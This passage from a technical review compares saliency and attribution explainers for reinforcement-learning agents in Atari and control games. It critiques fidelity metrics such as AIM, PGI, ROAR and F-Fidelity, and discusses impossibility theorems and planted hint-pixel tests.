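| Flappy Bird | TabularSHAP, 0.331 | SARFA, 0.573 | Integrated gradients, 3.104 | TabularSHAP, 1.685 |
| Breakout | DeepSHAP, 0.162 | GradientSHAP, 0.655 | Integrated gradients, 1.812 | DeepSHAP, 0.347 |
| Pong | DeepSHAP, 0.111 | Integrated gradients, 0.169 | GradientSHAP, 2.453 | DeepSHAP, 0.699 |

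On the four games that represent the state as a list of numbers, TabularSHAP scored best in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons, and LIME scored best in four of the eight PGI and PGU comparisons. On the image games, DeepSHAP scored best in four of eight comparisons.

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. On Dunk City Dynasty, TabularSHAP's AIM was 0.214 and LIME's was 0.215. Xiong and colleagues give no error bars, but chance could easily move a share of that size by 0.003, even if they used all 18,889 recorded states. TabularSHAP's leads are much wider on Lunar Lander (0.116 against 0.188 for DeepSHAP) and Cart Pole (0.134 against 0.260 for integrated gradients).

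The explainers have similar AUM results for Pong, from 0.148 to 0.169, so masking even the pixels an explainer ranked lowest usually changed the agent's action. Pong has six actions, so picking one at random would match the original action about 17 percent of the time.

### Opposite rankings on Cart Pole

In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The full results show how far the measures can disagree:

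| Explainer | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| Blur method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
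| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP has the best AIM, but its PGI is lower than its PGU, which means that adding noise to the features it ranked highest changed the agent's output less than adding noise to those it ranked lowest. LIME has the worst AIM, but its PGI is within 0.01 of the best. TabularSHAP therefore scores better than LIME on AIM and worse on PGI.

One likely reason is that the measures test different outputs. AIM checks which action the agent takes, whereas PGI measures the change in the output for a single action, which for a DQN is a Q-value. When a pole leans far over, the Q-values of both pushes may drop because a fall is close, while the direction of its swing determines which push the agent chooses. TabularSHAP's trees learn to predict the action, so its scores suit AIM. LIME explains the output for the chosen action, which Xiong and colleagues give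 as the reason for its good PGI and PGU results.

The size of the change also matters. When a pole is almost upright, its angle is already close to zero, so masking the angle with zero has little effect, even if the agent is very sensitive to noise in it.

Xiong and colleagues explain TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU differently, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis and gives imprecise results. But masking a feature with zero is also a perturbation, usually a larger one, so the same objection would apply to the AIM and AUM results, where TabularSHAP scored best.

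### Worse than a random ranking

XRL-Bench has no random baseline, but comparing an explainer's AIM with its AUM gives a rough substitute. If features were ranked at random, those at the top and bottom would be equally important on average, so the expected AIM and AUM would be the same. An explainer whose AIM is higher than its AUM therefore does worse than a random ranking would be expected to do.

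On Flappy Bird, AIM was higher than AUM for every explainer except TabularSHAP. GradientSHAP, for example, had an AIM of 0.631 and an AUM of 0.517. (The paper's text mistakenly says that AUM was higher, which would have been a good result.) Xiong and colleagues link the failure to the game's imbalance, since the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. AIM was also higher than AUM for SARFA on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, for the blur method on Lunar Lander, and for LIME on Cart Pole. In total, this happened in 10 of the 28 results on games that use lists of numbers as input.

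These failures show that an explainer's reputation from image classification does not reliably predict how well it will do on a particular agent. The ten explanations may still have been useful, since several of the same explainers did well on PGI in the same games.

### Stability in XRL-Bench

For stability, Xiong and colleagues used relative input stability (RIS), where lower values mean more stable explanations.

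| Game | Most stable | DeepSHAP | Least stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | TabularSHAP, 1.023 | 1.261 | LIME, 1.901 |
| Lunar Lander | DeepSHAP, 2.623 | 2.623 | SARFA, 6.408 |
| Cart Pole | Integrated gradients, 13.713 | 21.104 | Blur method, 54.694 |
| Flappy Bird | DeepSHAP, 7.355 | 7.355 | LIME, 14.691 |
| Breakout | Integrated gradients, 0.109 | 0.375 | GradientSHAP, 0.659 |
| Pong | DeepSHAP, 0.044 | 0.044 | GradientSHAP, 5.490 |

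Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP gives the most stable explanations. It came first in three of the six games, though it beat TabularSHAP by only 0.023 on Lunar Lander. They also conclude that perturbation methods are unstable, which matches the results on Cart Pole but not on every game. SARFA, a perturbation method, came second on Dunk City Dynasty, and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients, was the least stable explainer on both image games. GradientSHAP picks its reference states at random, so part of its score may reflect variation between runs rather than a response to the changed input.

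TabularSHAP's stability comes from its trees. A tree's output and TreeSHAP scores stay the same until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. A small change in the state often crosses none, regardless of how the agent's network responds. A good RIS for TabularSHAP is therefore only indirect evidence of how stable the basis for the agent's own decisions is.

### How much TabularSHAP's lead is worth

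TabularSHAP computes its scores from an imitation of the agent, but the masking tests query the agent itself. TabularSHAP's AIM and AUM results are therefore evidence in its favour: masking the features it ranked highest usually changed what the agent did.

Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the trees chose the same action as the agent. Imitations vary a great deal in how closely they match an agent, as Qian and Zhao's surrogates for Atari agents did. When the trees and the agent disagree, TabularSHAP explains an action that the agent did not take. An average over all states could hide poor explanations in the unusual states where an engineer needs good ones.

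The scoring rule also makes some explainers look better than they would in use. Xiong and colleagues kept the better of two rankings' scores on each measure, but a developer has to pick a ranking before seeing how it scores. An explainer's AIM could also come from one ranking and its PGI from the other, in which case neither ranking achieved both of the scores in the table.

For someone who needs a single explainer for Lunar Lander, DeepSHAP may be a safer choice than either of the leaders. It ranked first on stability, second on AIM, AUM and PGI, and third on PGU. These results do not hold for other games, since DeepSHAP had the lowest AUM of all seven explainers on Flappy Bird. Speed is unlikely to affect the choice for such a small state, because every explainer took less than 0.15 seconds.

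### Five perturbation methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared seven explainers on DQN agents. Four were occlusion, the blur method, SARFA and RISE, and the other three were versions of LIME with different segmentation algorithms (SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb). They chose two games that a DQN plays very well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that it plays badly (Pac-Man and Frostbite).

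They tuned each explainer, whereas Xiong and colleagues used default settings. They scored candidate settings on ten Pac-Man states with the insertion test, which uncovers a masked frame starting with the highest-ranked pixels. To check that ten states were enough, they ranked 28 versions of occlusion on those ten and on all 1,000 Pac-Man states. The two rankings correlated at about 0.95.

They also limited each explainer to settings that took no more than three seconds per map, which lowered the tuning scores of two explainers. SARFA scored 7.03 with the smallest regions, which took 12 seconds, but 1.46 with the best settings within the limit. Occlusion's score fell from 6.76 to 2.33. Both would probably have done better in the final comparison with more time.

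The final comparison ran the insertion test on 1,000 states from each game. The test had four versions, which used either the Q-value or the advantage and masked frames with either black or random colours. The table gives the best explainer for each version, with the score of random saliency maps in brackets. Higher scores are better, and some are negative because the agents gave strongly negative values to fully masked frames.

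| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random colours | Advantage, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion, 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA, 1.70 (0.06) | RISE, 1.10 (0.85) | RISE, −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME with Felzenszwalb, 7.48 (2.13) | LIME with SLIC, 0.71 (0.07) | LIME with Quickshift, −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE, 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA, 1.22 (0.16) | RISE, 0.92 (0.88) | Blur method, 0.38 (0.40) |
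| Space Invaders | LIME with SLIC, 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA, 0.59 (0.13) | RISE, −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME with Felzenszwalb or SLIC, 0.87 (0.89) |

With black masking, SARFA scored best on the advantage in three of the four games, which fits its purpose of explaining the agent's choice of action. Occlusion scored best on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME scored best on it in the other two.

Under random-colour masking, the explainers often did no better than random maps. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored higher on the advantage than every explainer, but only by 0.02. Scores varied so much between states (a standard deviation of about 4 in Space Invaders) that this gap is effectively a tie. Across all games and both outputs, 54 of 56 results beat the random maps under black masking, but only 21 did under random colours.

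Breakout was the exception to most of these patterns, with LIME scoring best on three of the four tests. Breakout scores also varied the most between states. The difference may be due to the game, the agent or the tuning, since settings that suit Pac-Man may not suit Breakout.

### The colour of the mask

The explainers that did best under black masking had used black to make their own maps. Huber and colleagues therefore tried occlusion with grey patches and SARFA with blurred ones, and kept the other settings the same. These are the results for Pac-Man:

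| Explainer | Output measured | Test with black | Test with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random maps | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random maps | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the patch from black to grey moved occlusion from the best result to below random maps on one test, and had the opposite effect on the other. On Frostbite, the same change lowered occlusion's score from 5.65 to 0.50 under black and raised it from 0.56 to 3.54 under random colours. The agent, the states and the method were the same throughout.

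The result for grey patches may arise because random colours average out to mid-grey, so a grey patch's effect on the network is closer to that of the test's random colours than a black patch's is. Huber and colleagues found that blur's scores depended just as much on the type of test, which is more surprising because the method's developers chose blurring to avoid depending on any one colour.

RISE came closest to working on every test. It had the best Q-value result under random colours in three games, and it beat random maps on every test except the advantage under random colours in Frostbite and Space Invaders. However, it was much weaker under black masking. In Pac-Man, for instance, it scored 1.01 on the Q-value, against 3.08 for occlusion.

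Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods can identify in general which region mattered most. Each measures a narrower kind of importance. In Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black patches shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, while occlusion with black patches shows which objects mattered for the agent's estimate of how good its situation was. Huber and colleagues recommend first deciding which question to answer, then searching for settings that suit it.

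### The scrambling test and the blur method

In the scrambling test described earlier, occlusion, SARFA and RISE depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in tests on image classifiers. The blur method depended little on the output layer until Huber and colleagues changed it to score each region only by its effect on the chosen action.

The insertion results fit this diagnosis, since the original blur method did not get the top score outright on any of the 16 tests, which also scored random maps. Huber and colleagues published no insertion scores for the repaired version, so it is unknown whether it ranks pixels better than the original.

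### A newer comparison with a clear winner

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared six explainers on six games and simulators with visual input, including Super Mario Bros, Enduro, Seaquest and a highway-driving task. Their own method, VisionMask, scored best in 17 of the 18 fidelity comparisons. The exception was the deletion test on Super Mario Bros, where RISE scored 18.9 percent and VisionMask 20.4 percent (lower is better).

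VisionMask is a separate network trained to produce a saliency map for each action of one particular agent. Training replaces the pixels outside the map with background and adjusts the map until the agent chooses its original action from what remains, with a penalty for highlighting too much. One test, called accuracy, measures how often the agent's action stays the same when the image is masked this way. VisionMask scored between 87.8 and 99.6 percent.

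Zuo and colleagues used separate states for training and testing, so VisionMask did not just memorise the answers. But Explainer was the only other method built for this task. Like VisionMask, it learns its maps by keeping and hiding parts of the input, and it came second on insertion in four of the six environments. The result is good evidence that training a network to find sufficient pixels works, but weaker evidence that VisionMask identifies the agent's reasons better than the other methods do.

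A map can also score well on the accuracy test by leaving nearly the whole frame visible, since the agent will then usually choose the same action. RISE's maps gave nearly equal scores to almost all pixels, yet RISE reached 80.5 to 92.6 percent accuracy.

The same evenness helps explain why RISE was the most stable explainer in all six environments, since a nearly flat map has little room to change. Zuo and colleagues also attribute its stability to their test, in which they created the neighbouring images with the same kind of perturbation that RISE uses. LIME was the least stable in every environment.

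Even the choice between insertion and deletion could reverse a ranking. On Ms. Pacman, SARFA beat RISE on deletion, where lower is better (18.8 percent against 26.2), but lost on insertion, where higher is better (15.6 percent against 45.7).

The fill used for hidden pixels also affected the scores here. On Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score ranged from 51.7 percent with black to 67.5 percent with the background colour, but black gave the best deletion score. The stability figures are less dependable because the main results give VisionMask an instability score of 38.0 percent on this game, while the experiments with variants give 62.6 percent for what appears to be the same default version.

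SARFA and the blur method did far worse on PPO agents than on DQN agents. In the four games with PPO agents, the agent kept its original action in only 17 to 46 percent of states when it saw only what the methods' maps highlighted. In the two environments with DQN agents, it did so in 75 to 98 percent. The type of agent could be the cause, since SARFA was designed around Q-values, which a PPO agent does not output. But there were only six environments, and the two types of agent never played the same game, so differences between the environments could explain the gap equally well.

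### What the comparisons agree on

The most consistent result is that the original blur method never came first in Huber and colleagues' 16 insertion tests, XRL-Bench's 24 fidelity comparisons or Zuo and colleagues' 18. Together with the scrambling test, this is a good reason not to use the method in its original form to explain an agent's choice of action.

The studies seem to disagree about SARFA. Under black masking, Huber and colleagues found that it scored well above the blur method on the advantage in every game, for example 1.70 to 0.15 in Pac-Man. In XRL-Bench, the two were nearly level on AIM, which also concerns the choice of action. The fill SARFA uses to hide parts of the input probably accounts for much of the difference, and may matter more than its formula. When Huber and colleagues gave SARFA blurred patches, its Pac-Man score fell to 0.23, not far above the blur method's.

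Most of the leading explainers have never been compared with each other. Huber and colleagues did not test TabularSHAP, DeepSHAP or integrated gradients, and Xiong and colleagues did not test occlusion or RISE. The three studies cover 11 explainers between them, while Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents or making them interpretable. None of the three includes SVERL, the framework that applies conditional Shapley values to agents. Each study also used a single trained agent per game, so a ranking may be specific to that agent.

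A larger study with the same tests would probably still not find one best explainer, because explainers did best when the test resembled their own calculation. Trees that predict actions did best on a test of actions, black patches on a test with black masking, and learned masks on a test of masks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, notes that scores for image classifiers likewise depend on the size of the masked regions, the replacement values and the output measured. Testing an agent also requires choosing between state value and advantage, a choice that does not arise with classifiers.

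Developers can still use these results to shortlist explainers, but they then have to test each one on their own agent, using the output and the kind of masking that match their question, and random rankings as a baseline. If they care about outcomes, they also need to measure how much the agent's performance drops without the critical features. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes this test, but none of the three studies ran it.

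Explainers could also be compared on a system whose workings are fully known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a differentiable program that exactly matches a standard emulator on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now check an explainer's account of how a joystick movement changes the screen against the console's actual code. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any explainers on it, and a neural network that plays on it is as opaque as before, because only the console's mechanism is known.

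## Can a fidelity score be wrong about what the policy depends on?

A fidelity score can be wrong about what the policy depends on. A masking test can make a feature look important only because the policy responds erratically to the strange input that masking creates, and it can miss a feature because another one carries the same information. Two reasonable tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Most of the evidence comes from image and text classifiers, but the same problems arise for agents and are sometimes worse.

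### Inputs that the agent never meets

Suppose a lander is high above the pad and falling fast, and a test masks its height by setting it to zero. The altered state describes a lander at pad level that is still falling fast, with neither leg touching the ground. The game hardly ever produces this combination, so training did little to shape the network's output for it. If the action changes, AIM counts height as important, but the change may be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar input.

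In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and the first network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels it needed.

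Unfamiliar inputs can still be useful evidence. Researchers found the proxy goal in CoinRun by moving the coin, which also put the agent in a situation it had never encountered. But a deployed agent might have to play a level with a moved coin, whereas no agent will ever have to land a craft whose height contradicts its speed.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

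1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained on randomly masked images. A good explanation should lower accuracy more.

Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking on this test. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat the random ranking.

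ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. The road-sign network, for example, uses only direction. A correct explanation ranks direction first, so ROAR hides direction and trains a new network, which learns to use distance instead and drives just as well. The correct explanation therefore gets a bad score, the same one a wrong explanation that ranked distance first would get. With an agent, retraining can also change which states the policy visits.

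Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is removed. They recommend masking at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. Such a drop can show that a group of features matters, but not which of them the original network used.

Their check on artificial data illustrates the problem, although they present it as a success. They generated 16 features that shared a source of noise, but only four carried signal about the label. They then tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the other 12 first. When they masked features in that order, a linear model's accuracy soon fell if they didn't retrain it, but held until they began masking the four signal features if they did.

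Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR was right to reject the ranking. However, because the 12 features contain the shared noise, a linear model fitted to these data can subtract them to reduce the noise in the other four. The original model did depend on the 12 features, and the test without retraining detected this. ROAR correctly identified which features were informative about the label, but this is different from identifying which features the model depended on. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more an indicator of a dataset's key features than a measure of one particular model.

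Masks can also leak information. If an explainer masks the ball in every Pong frame, the masked patch still shows where the ball was, and a retrained agent can track the patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another fault, a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

### Fine-tuning a copy

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, change the network less. They fine-tune a copy of it on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share β. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of its top-ranked features from the copy's input, again up to β, so the amount removed stays within the range used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning masks do not depend on any explainer, so they carry no information about an explanation, and the same copy can be used to test every explainer.

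The share of the explanation that they hide is:

α = min(α₀, βn/s)

Here n is the number of inputs, s is the number in the explanation, and α₀ is the share of those s inputs that the tester would like to hide. With 1,000 inputs, 400 of them in the explanation, and α₀ = 0.5, the tester would hide 200. If β is 0.1, the tester can hide at most 100, so α falls to 0.25.

To check their metric against a known order, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation from an established method and made five worse versions by adding more and more noise. The table shows how well each metric recovered that order on two image collections when it masked the top-ranked pixels. A correlation of −1 is perfect, and +1 means the order was exactly reversed.

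| Metric | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Random partial masking, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, noisier explanations scored better under ordinary masking and ROAR. F-Fidelity did best overall, but in three of the four columns, hiding only a random part of the explanation worked equally well without fine-tuning. The "correct" order also depends on the assumption that adding noise makes an explanation worse, which may not be true if the explanation was wrong to begin with.

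When the metrics masked the lowest-ranked pixels instead, all four recovered the order perfectly. This did not hold for sensor readings from boilers. Ordinary masking did well there with the top-ranked inputs (−0.98), but with the lowest-ranked inputs, where a perfect score is +1, it scored only 0.22, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

Zheng and colleagues did not test agents. To do so, an evaluator would need targets for the fine-tuning, most naturally the original policy's actions. Small states are also a problem. Lunar Lander has eight features, so a limit of 10 percent would not allow the tester to hide even one. The fine-tuned copy can also come to depend on different features from the original. For example, if fine-tuning sometimes hides direction from the road-sign network, the copy may start using distance.

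### Realistic replacements and trained absences

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to keep the network unchanged and choose more realistic replacement values. Instead of setting the lander's height to zero, the tester could draw a height from recorded states with a similar speed and no leg contact. This is the conditional average from the discussion of Shapley values, and correlated features can make it misleading here too. On a road sign that gives 10 miles, the only realistic replacement for "right" is "right", so the test changes nothing and direction looks irrelevant even when the network uses only direction. Sarpong and Commey note that this approach also requires estimating how the features vary together, which is hard when there are many features.

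Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter rule. They call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

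Consider the small policy f = 2a + b + 0c − 1.5 in the state (1, 1, 1). An attribution of 2 for feature a correctly predicts that masking a with zero lowers f by 2. But this result is valid only if the policy learned during training to treat a zero as "a is missing".

Madsen and colleagues' language model learns by filling in hidden words, so inputs with hidden words resemble its training data. A developer could do the same for an agent by replacing random features with a placeholder during training. This might produce a different policy, but the developer would be testing the same policy they deploy, which neither ROAR nor F-Fidelity allows. However, the explanation would no longer be purely post hoc. For a policy already trained in the ordinary way, the rule disqualifies most masking tests and provides no replacement.

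### Explainers that match the test

In the earlier comparisons, explainers tended to score best when the test resembled their own calculation. With some metrics, this resemblance can guarantee a perfect score.

One such metric, infidelity, measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the output. The tester changes some features, adds up their scores, compares the total with the actual change in the output, and squares the difference. Infidelity is the average squared difference, so lower is better. In the invented Pong example, occlusion gives the ball a score of 7 and the paddle a score of 6. If the test hides one object at a time, the Q-value falls by exactly 7 for the ball and 6 for the paddle, so infidelity is 0. A proof in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses the same fact, that scores equal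 to the drops from removing single features always get a perfect result on this version of the test.

Which explainer scores better depends on how many objects the test hides. When it hides both, occlusion predicts a fall of 13, but the actual fall is 10, so the squared gap is 9. The Shapley values of 5.5 and 4.5 predict this fall exactly, because they have to add up to 10, but each is wrong by 1.5 when the test hides only one object.

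Occlusion suits someone who wants to know what happens when one object disappears, because it measures exactly that. For the same reason, its perfect score is unsurprising, and is neither evidence of fidelity in general nor an independent check. A fairer comparison would include changes that none of the explainers used to compute their scores.

Worse, an explainer may score well by exploiting a weakness in the test. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) point out that an explainer could do well on the deletion test by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The output would then fall whether or not the network had relied on those pixels. They want anyone who introduces a metric to publish a short form listing the metric's assumptions, supporting evidence, known failures and ways to game it.

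Agreement between explainers is not an independent check either, because methods that share assumptions can share errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared three attribution methods on the internal features of a small language model. The methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but at only 0.28 or less with the effects measured by changing the features directly.

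### When criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank two explanations of some model output in opposite orders. To prove that this happens, they construct a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table scores three attributions of that output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-ranked features, and infidelity removes one feature at a time.

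| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one of the three criteria, and none of the scores is a measurement error. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Features 2 and 3 alone produce 7. Removing features 3 and 4 together reduces the output most, because features 1 and 2 produce so little without them.

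According to Shanklin and colleagues, such conflicts arise because an attribution has no fixed meaning. A reader can take it as a prediction of the effect of removing each feature, a ranking of features by importance, or a set of features sufficient for the decision, and each reading needs a different test. The researchers advise auditors to decide what the user needs to learn from the explanation, choose the comparisons, scoring rule and averaging method to suit, and publish their reasons with the score. Those reasons can come from the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it.

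They illustrate this with the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. The Shapley ranking divides responsibility sensibly, but it is a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

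For agents, the advice means choosing a test that suits the decision it will inform. A developer who suspects that an agent ignores the coin should change only the coin and observe what the agent does. A teammate who needs a brief cue is helped more by features that are sufficient to predict the agent's next move.

Some disagreement arises because researchers calculate the same metrics in different ways. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that these differences significantly affect the scores. They also applied reliability measures from psychological testing to scores for individual saliency maps and found that the metrics could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four metrics on a transparent model, where the right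 answer was known, and found them too unreliable for real use. Averaging over many states should reduce the noise in a score, but it cannot resolve a conflict like the one in the table.

### What theory rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some attributions cannot, on their own, answer simple questions about a model. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its baseline average. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

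Suppose a lander's preference for firing its main engine depends only on how fast it is falling. Its current speed is 1, the baseline speed is 0, and the preference is 0 at both. Completeness then requires the score for speed to be 0 − 0 = 0. In policy A, the preference dips to −0.5 at a speed of 0.5 and is rising again at 1. In policy B, it climbs to 0.5 at a speed of 0.5 and is falling again at 1. In policy C, it is 0 at every speed. Falling slightly faster would raise the preference in A, lower it in B, and leave it unchanged in C, but speed gets the same score in all three.

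The general result assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of models can combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with straight-line segments outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour correctly, and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states:

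specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any attribution score and any local behaviour, some model has both. A model whose output rises can therefore have the same attributions as one whose output falls, as A and B do.

This is a worst case, and the problem might be less severe in trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

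The theorems don't rule out every use of attribution. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and gradients reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorems also assume features that vary continuously, so they don't cover a yes-or-no input such as leg contact. An attribution can still serve its intended purpose, which is to divide the difference between the current output and the baseline output among the features.

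These results apply only to someone who looks at the attribution and nothing else, but a developer can also query the policy. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, roughly 20,000 queries would detect a dependence more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. Running a small control network that many times is quick. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is impractical for testing every pixel of an Atari frame.

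*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions if they involve a group of correlated features. Its remedy is to score groups instead of single features. In the Pong example, that would mean giving the bonus of 3 to the ball and paddle as a pair. (The earlier impossibility result about correlated features concerned rankings that have to hold across retrained models, whereas these theorems concern one model at a time.)

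### Planting a known dependence

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training an agent to depend on something they chose, then checking whether the explainer finds it. Greydanus and colleagues did this to test their blur method on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, in which one lit pixel showed the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. They trained new agents to predict the expert's moves and called them "overfit" because they could do this just by reading the hints. Control agents had the same training but saw random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

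Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels.

They also surveyed 31 university students, who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students chose the agent with the more robust strategy:

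| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Correct answers rose from 11 to 18. After seeing the maps, 67.7 percent of the students said that the overfit agent mainly used the hint pixels, the same percentage that had named the ball without the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the improvement. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

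The experiment also has a technical gap. Greydanus and colleagues expected the overfit agents to rely on the hints, but they do not report testing this by scrambling a trained agent's hints to see whether its play collapsed. In some frames, the maps also highlighted the ball, so the agents may have used both the ball and the hints. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data show that this check matters because a researcher can control which features are informative and still be wrong about which ones the model uses.

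Such a test is also fairly easy to pass. The blur method passed despite its poor result in the scrambling test. Hint pixels are about as easy to find as a dependence can be, because they never move, are separate from the game, and are enough on their own to determine the action. An explainer that misses them is not worth using, but even one that finds them could miss a proxy like CoinRun's, which was tied to the level's layout.

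Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of 100 sentences, either by adding an emotional clause or by deleting the only emotional word, and tested whether attributions could identify the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions. If the same holds for agents, a test that adds pixels would overstate how well attributions work, because policies can also depend on what is absent, such as a lander's legs not yet touching the ground.

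In a planted test closer to a natural policy, the researcher would train the agent with two cues that always agree, as the coin and the wall did. The researcher would then separate the cues in the game to find out which one the agent had learned to follow, before scoring the explainers on whether they identified it.

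## Do people draw correct conclusions from attributions?

People often draw false conclusions from attributions, even faithful ones. A saliency map can correctly show that covering part of the screen would change the agent's output, but it doesn't show what the agent uses that part for. Readers have to infer that themselves and may get it wrong.

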